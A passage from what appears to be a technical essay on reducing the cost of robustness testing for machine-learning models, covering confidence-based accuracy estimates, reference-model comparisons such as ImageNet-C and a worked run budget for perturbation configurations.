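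*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) set up confidence estimates on maths problems in some languages and tested them in others. The calibration error, or average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.14 for token probabilities and 0.08 for an estimate based on agreement. Average confidence can't differ from overall accuracy by more than the calibration error, so using the agreement-based estimate to predict accuracy would be off by at most 8 percentage points on average. Combining token probabilities with agreement worked well when the test problems were similar to those used for setup, but worse than agreement alone when they differed.

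*From Critic to Confidence* (2026) trained models to predict the prices of household appliances and tested them on electronics. Confidence predicted error much less well after the switch, both for the original model and for one trained on worked examples. The decline was smaller for estimates from a critic, a component that learns during reinforcement learning to predict how good an answer will be. The switch changed the language and the product, and typing errors or paraphrases could affect confidence differently.

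Like coverage and uncertainty scores, all these methods require running the tested model on every altered input, so labelling a subsample is simpler unless checking the answers takes a lot of work. Even then, a tester should check some answers and correct the estimate with the difference method.

### Another model's drops

ImageNet-C, the standard image benchmark, already scores models relative to another model. Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a network's error over the five severities of a corruption and divide it by AlexNet's total. If a network averages 40% error under blur and AlexNet averages 80%, the score is 0.50. The division stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the average over all types, but it doesn't assume that AlexNet's errors predict other networks' errors.

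If AlexNet's accuracy drops predicted another network's, that network's drop would be the same multiple of AlexNet's for every corruption. Special training can break this pattern. For example, a network that Yin and colleagues trained with noise lost far less accuracy than a normally trained one under noise but far more under fog.

Average drops are more similar among networks trained in the ordinary way. Guillory and colleagues report a mean drop under synthetic corruption of 36 points for AlexNet, 37 for ResNet-50 and 32 for the much deeper ResNet-152, but only 20 for a network trained on heavily altered images. AlexNet's average would therefore have predicted ResNet-50's well and the specially trained network's poorly. Similar averages don't prove that the drops match for each corruption, although ResNet34's confidence did rank corruptions well for two larger classifiers.

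The most promising reference is probably an earlier version of the same model. A developer who has measured all 1,296 configurations on one version could run about 30 of them on the next and correlate the two sets of drops. If the correlation is 0.9, its 95% interval is about 0.80 to 0.95, which is good enough for deciding what to test first. The old drops can't reveal a weakness that the new training introduced, so the 30 should include some configurations that were harmless on the earlier version.

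A simulator can also serve as a reference, and training the models in it briefly before testing can make it a better one. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* gave the robot-control models a small amount of extra training in the REALM simulator before testing them there. The average error in the relative harm of the four kinds of change fell from 0.110 to 0.041, on a scale from 0 to 1. Too much extra training made the models repeat fixed movements, which hid how well they would cope with change.

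### A worked budget

These methods can be combined. For example, a complete test of four perturbations at six levels each, on 10,000 labelled pictures, needs 12.96 million model runs. The numbers of invalid configurations and candidates below are invented.

1. **Compute similarity.** Apply all 1,295 perturbed configurations to 500 pictures and calculate SSIM. This takes no runs of the tested model. If altering a picture takes 0.09 times as long as classifying it, the alterations take as long as about 58,000 runs.
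2. **Exclude invalid configurations.** Ask people to label 20 pictures from each of 60 configurations, spread over the perturbation types and the range of SSIM. Use their answers to set limits, which may have to differ between types. Suppose this excludes 300 configurations, 20 of them with one or two active perturbations.
3. **Measure the low-order configurations.** Run all the clean pictures, then run 1,250 of them under each of the 170 configurations with one or two active perturbations. Include the 20 invalid ones, because the predictor can still learn from them.
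4. **Predict the rest.** Predict the drops for the remaining 845 valid configurations. Measure 40 of these, chosen at random, to find out how large the prediction errors are.
5. **Measure the candidates.** Discard a predicted configuration only if a more faithful one has a larger drop even after adding a margin for error. With a margin of 8 points, a predicted drop of 20 survives a more faithful configuration with a drop of 25 but not one with a drop of 30. Suppose 100 candidates remain.
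6. **Confirm the leaders.** Run the best 40 configurations on the 8,750 pictures that the subsample left out. Fresh pictures correct for drops that looked large partly by luck.

| Step | Runs of the tested model |
|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 10,000 |
| 170 low-order configurations × 1,250 | 212,500 |
| 40 random checks × 1,250 | 50,000 |
| 100 candidates × 1,250 | 125,000 |
| 40 leading configurations × 8,750 | 350,000 |
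| *Total* | *747,500* |

The total is 5.8% of the complete test. Without the predictor, the tester would run all 995 valid configurations on the subsample and confirm the same 40. That would take about 1.6 million runs, or 12.4% of the complete test, so subsampling provides most of the saving. A tester with a fast model may prefer to skip the prediction and avoid its errors.

The main risk in the reduced test plan is that a combination of three or four perturbations does far more harm than expected from its pairs. If the predictor is badly wrong about 5% of the higher-order configurations, the 40 random checks have an 87% chance of including at least one of them. If it is badly wrong about only 1%, the chance is 33%, so the checks will probably miss an interaction that rare.

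Even this plan may be too expensive for agents. At Shi and colleagues' prices for SWE-bench Verified, all 171 low-order configurations would cost about $122,000 to $160,000. Testing only 100 of the 500 tasks per configuration would cut this to a fifth, but the margin of error would be about 7 points if answers changed as often as in the first example. Running all 500 tasks clean and under each of the 20 single perturbations would cost about $15,000 to $20,000, with a margin of about 3 points. The tester could then spend any remaining budget on pairs of perturbations that are likely to occur together in use.
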